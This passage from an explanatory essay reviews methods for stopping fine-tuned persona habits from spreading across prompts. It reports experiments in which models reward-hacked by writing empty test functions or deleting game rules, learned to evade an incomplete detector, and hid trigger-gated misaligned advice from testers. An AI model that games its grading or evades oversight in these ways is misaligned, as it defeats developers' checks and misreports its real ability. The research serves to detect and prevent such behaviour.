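
A grid of 15 training personas by 15 test personas has 225 cells, so collecting 23,500 answers per cell would require 5.3 million answers per checkpoint. About 1,100 answers per cell would be enough to detect a rise from 0.1% to 1%. A developer could start with that number and collect larger samples only for suspicious cells. The larger samples should contain only new answers, because at the 5% significance level about 11 of 225 unchanged cells would look suspicious by chance.

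Repeated answers to one question also give less information than answers to different questions. If the *m* answers to each question have a correlation of ρ, the test needs 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times as many answers as it would if they were all independent. With ten answers per question and a correlation of 0.2, that is 2.8 times. It is usually better to ask more questions than to repeat the same ones.

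### Persona-preserving regularization

The Persona Hierarchy Model suggests that a habit will stay local if training leaves the default persona alone. Zhao and colleagues turned this into a method, persona-preserving regularization. In supervised fine-tuning, the model minimises the average of

−log π_θ(*y* | *x*, *c*) + *D*(π₀(· | *x*, *c*ᵣ) ‖ π_θ(· | *x*, *c*ᵣ))

The first term trains the model to give the example answer *y* under the training prompt *c*. The second penalises *D*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original model π₀ and the model in training, under a reference prompt *c*ᵣ. *D* is zero when the two models have identical next-token probabilities. Zhao and colleagues used the default prompt, with no added system message, as the reference. A simpler version mixes the original model's own answers under that prompt into the training data.

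They taught two habits under "You are a helpful assistant", a prompt from which habits normally spread widely.

| Habit and model | Under the training prompt, without → with penalty | Under other prompts, without → with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Goblins, Qwen3-4B | 56.0% → 61.0% | 39.4% → 4.5% |
| Goblins, Llama-3.1-8B | 60.1% → 64.0% | 50.5% → 6.1% |
| Reward hacking, Qwen3-4B | 69.0% → 74.2% | 69.5% → 10.7% |
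| Reward hacking, Llama-3.1-8B | 87.9% → 86.7% | 87.1% → 24.5% |

The models learned the habits about as well as before, and the penalty made those habits less common under prompts where it had never applied. Mixing in the original model's answers worked equally well. But a rate of 24.5% under other prompts is still high.

Confining a habit can also make it harder to find. Zhao and colleagues trained a model on risky financial advice with an arbitrary trigger in the system prompt. The penalty cut misaligned answers to between 2% and 5% under other prompts, but they remained at about 60% or more when the trigger was present. A tester who did not know the trigger might conclude that the model was nearly safe.

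For reinforcement learning, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a flaw in the grading. The model could define its own test function, and an empty one earned as much reward as a correct solution. They again applied the penalty under the default prompt, but this time they computed it on answers written by the model in training and reversed the direction of the divergence. This version heavily penalizes outputs that the original model almost never produces. In a choice between two options, raising the probability of one from 0.1% to 50% gives a divergence of 2.76, while raising it from 40% to 50% gives 0.02. The penalty is therefore much larger for a newly discovered exploit than for solving somewhat more problems.

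| Training | Average accuracy under four prompts | Reward hacking under the four prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 0% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 44.0% | 42–55% |
| With an ordinary KL penalty | 40.3% | 0% |
| With an inoculation prompt | 39.1% | 23–45% |
| With persona-preserving regularization | 44.2% | 0–0.2% |

The ordinary penalty keeps the model close to the original under the training prompt itself, so it prevented the exploit but also most of the learning. Both penalties had a weight of 0.05, and a lighter ordinary penalty might have preserved more of the gain. The inoculation prompt described the exploit and allowed it, which may have led the model to find it more often. Inoculation looks better for preventing wider misbehaviour. *Inoculation Adapters* cites a reduction of 75–90% in emergent misalignment from reward hacking in large-scale training.

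These results are promising but narrow. The reinforcement learning test used one small model, one exploit and 150 test problems, with three runs per method. A rate of 0.2% is one answer in 450, so the true rate could be as high as 1%. The supervised tests covered only a few habits, in models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

In reinforcement learning, the penalty also prevented the exploit under the training prompt. That was useful for stopping cheating, but a developer who wants the model to sound nerdy under one prompt might lose some of that style. The penalty also preserves the starting model's existing habits, so a model that mentions goblins by default would keep doing so. It also adds computation at every step, because the original model must score text under the reference prompt and, in reinforcement learning, the new model must generate extra answers.

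### Training only the later layers

Mukherjee and colleagues limited the spread of unsafe advice by choosing which three consecutive layers of a model to train and freezing the rest. For each choice of layers, they fitted a line relating the rate of unsafe answers on the trained topic to the rate on another topic, with both rates on the probit scale. The slope from medical to do-it-yourself advice was 0.63 when they trained the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained the last three. If unsafe answers rose from 16% to 84% on medical questions and started at 10% on do-it-yourself questions, the do-it-yourself rate would reach 49% with the steeper slope and 29% with the shallower one.

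Training only the last layers gave a lower slope than training only the first layers in 48 of 50 comparisons within a single model. Training only the early layers sometimes spread the behaviour more than training the whole model. For one pair of topics, OLMo-3-7B had a slope of 1.15 when the first layers were trained, 0.82 when all layers were trained and 0.69 when the last layers were trained.

A low slope is useful only if the behaviour spreads less at the same level of learning, so the researchers also paired runs with nearly equal rates of unsafe answers on the trained topic. Across all pairs, training the last layers reduced unsafe answers on other topics by a median of only 2 percentage points, but the median reduction was 28 points where at least half of the answers on the trained topic were unsafe. The method therefore helps mainly with behaviours that a model has learned thoroughly.

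Low-rank training, which restricts the form of each update, and weight decay each changed the slope by at most 0.13. Both reduce leakage mainly by weakening the habit everywhere. Different learning schedules did not clearly help either. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* and found that none produced much better behaviour on other questions at the same level of success on the training task.

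Flattery spread equally regardless of which layers the researchers trained, with slopes near 1. This is a bad sign for limiting the spread of goblin mentions, because a playful style may also spread easily from one subject to another. Nobody has measured these slopes between personas. The method also limits how far useful skills spread. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained a model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, training later layers again gave shallower slopes, so the skill carried over less to other kinds of text.

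### What an incomplete detector misses

OpenAI filtered creature words out of its data and could also have penalised them during training. Both remedies depend on recognising every form of the habit. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) show in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* that a model can learn the forms a detector misses. In one toy task, a small model answered simple questions and earned extra reward for using "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed". Their detector recognised every word except "indeed". When they penalised the answers it flagged, the model learned to say that a banana is "indeed" yellow. Filtering out flagged answers had a similar effect across their six toy tasks.

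Penalising goblins and gremlins could have produced more raccoons in the same way, as long as the Nerdy reward still favoured whimsical creatures. Removing the reward was a better choice because the model would then no longer be rewarded for substituting another creature.

Ward and colleagues use the detector to decide which parts of the model learn from each answer. They add two small modules to a frozen model. Training on an unflagged answer updates both modules, while training on a flagged answer updates only the one they delete after training. Since the detector doesn't affect the reward, training doesn't reward the model for evading it.

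The researchers tested this on an arithmetic game in which Qwen3-8B could cheat in three ways, only one of which the detector recognised. A penalty eliminated that kind of cheating, but the model then cheated by removing one of the game's rules in about 26% of its answers. With the two modules, the model cheated in up to 38% of answers during training and almost never after the researchers deleted one of them. The share of problems it solved was also about 16 percentage points higher than before training. When both modules learned from every answer, cheating remained at about 22% after the deletion, so nearly eliminating it depended on separating the modules' updates.

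The method still needs a detector that recognises some forms of the behaviour, and the disposable module has to generalise from those forms to the others. The disposable module can also absorb useful skills, which are lost when it is removed. To prevent this, Ward and colleagues regularly trained the module they meant to keep on its own, preferably on tasks that offered no way to cheat. Without this training, performance on two of the toy tasks fell nearly to zero.

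*Inoculation Adapters* describes a related method that needs examples of the unwanted trait instead of a detector. A developer trains a module to show the trait, attaches it while the model learns the real task, and then removes it. On average over nine experiments, the plain version suppressed unwanted traits more strongly than inoculation prompting, and fewer prompts brought them back. But the model also kept less of what it was supposed to learn. OpenAI could have attached a module trained to mention goblins while the rest of the model learned to be nerdy, but only if it had suspected in advance that goblins would be a problem.

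### A separate module for each persona

If every persona had its own weights, training one could not change another. Developers can come close to this by freezing a shared model and training a small added module for each persona. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) did so for four styles (warm, impersonal, concise and thorough) in *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants*. A small classifier, called a router, activates the matching module or a mixture of modules for each request. In comparisons scored by a judging model, the system had a 61.7% win rate against persona prompts chosen by the same router, with ties counting as half. It showed no statistically significant loss on four standard benchmarks.

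Adding behaviours to a shared model takes little memory. In *LARA* (2026), seven behaviours added 33 megabytes, for a total of 3.12 gigabytes, compared with 21.6 gigabytes for seven full copies. *Decoupling Logic from Persona* (2026) describes a system that switches between characters by replacing a module in place, without reloading the model.

The router creates a new way for habits to leak, because a wrong choice gives the user another persona's habits even though the module is intact. In Shen and colleagues' system, the router chose correctly for 222 of 247 requests that combined two styles. The router in *LARA* also gave one programming behaviour about a third of the weight that belonged to a similar one. In a product like ChatGPT, where users pick a personality from a menu, the menu could replace the router.

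Separate modules would have suited the goblin case well, because deleting the Nerdy module would have deleted everything the model had learned from the Nerdy reward. But a habit can still spread between modules. If a user switches personality mid-conversation, the earlier mentions of goblins stay in the next module's input. And if developers train the shared model on answers from the Nerdy module, the habit enters every persona again. Shen and colleagues' main comparisons measured how well answers suited users' preferences, so a grid test of such a system for leakage would be worth running.

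### Choosing among the remedies

| Remedy | What the developer must know | Main cost | What can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the reward | Which reward favours the habit | An audit and further training | What the model has already learned |
| Filter the data | Every form of the habit | Lost legitimate examples | Unlisted forms |
| Add an instruction | That the habit exists | Space in every prompt | The habit in the weights |
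| Inoculation prompt | The habit, and a prompt that elicits it | Some loss of wanted traits | The habit under related prompts |
| Persona-preserving regularization | A reference prompt with good behaviour | Extra computation at every step | The habit under its training prompt |
| Train later layers only | Which layers give a low slope | Skills that carry over less | Traits that spread easily, like flattery |
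| Disposable module (Ward and colleagues) | How to detect some forms of the habit | Sometimes weaker performance | Forms unlike the detected ones |
| One module per persona | A fixed list of personas | Training every module, and routing errors | Habits in the shared model |

Ordinary KL penalties take little compute, but in experiments reported in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025), they prevented a model from learning tasks that differed greatly from its usual behaviour. The paper recommends mixing carefully chosen safety examples into the training data, which lengthens training in proportion to their number.

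OpenAI had no particular reason to look for goblins before GPT-5.1, so a remedy that targets a named habit could not have prevented them. Persona-preserving regularization, later-layer training and separate modules could have been in place from the start, because they restrict where any habit can spread. Persona-preserving regularization has the most direct evidence, since Zhao and colleagues tested it on goblins. Separate modules restrict spread most firmly, as long as developers don't reuse the modules' outputs.

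Once developers have found a habit, they can address its causes by removing the reward that encouraged it and filtering the training data. An instruction to the model can help until the next model is ready, and OpenAI used one for GPT-5.5 in Codex.
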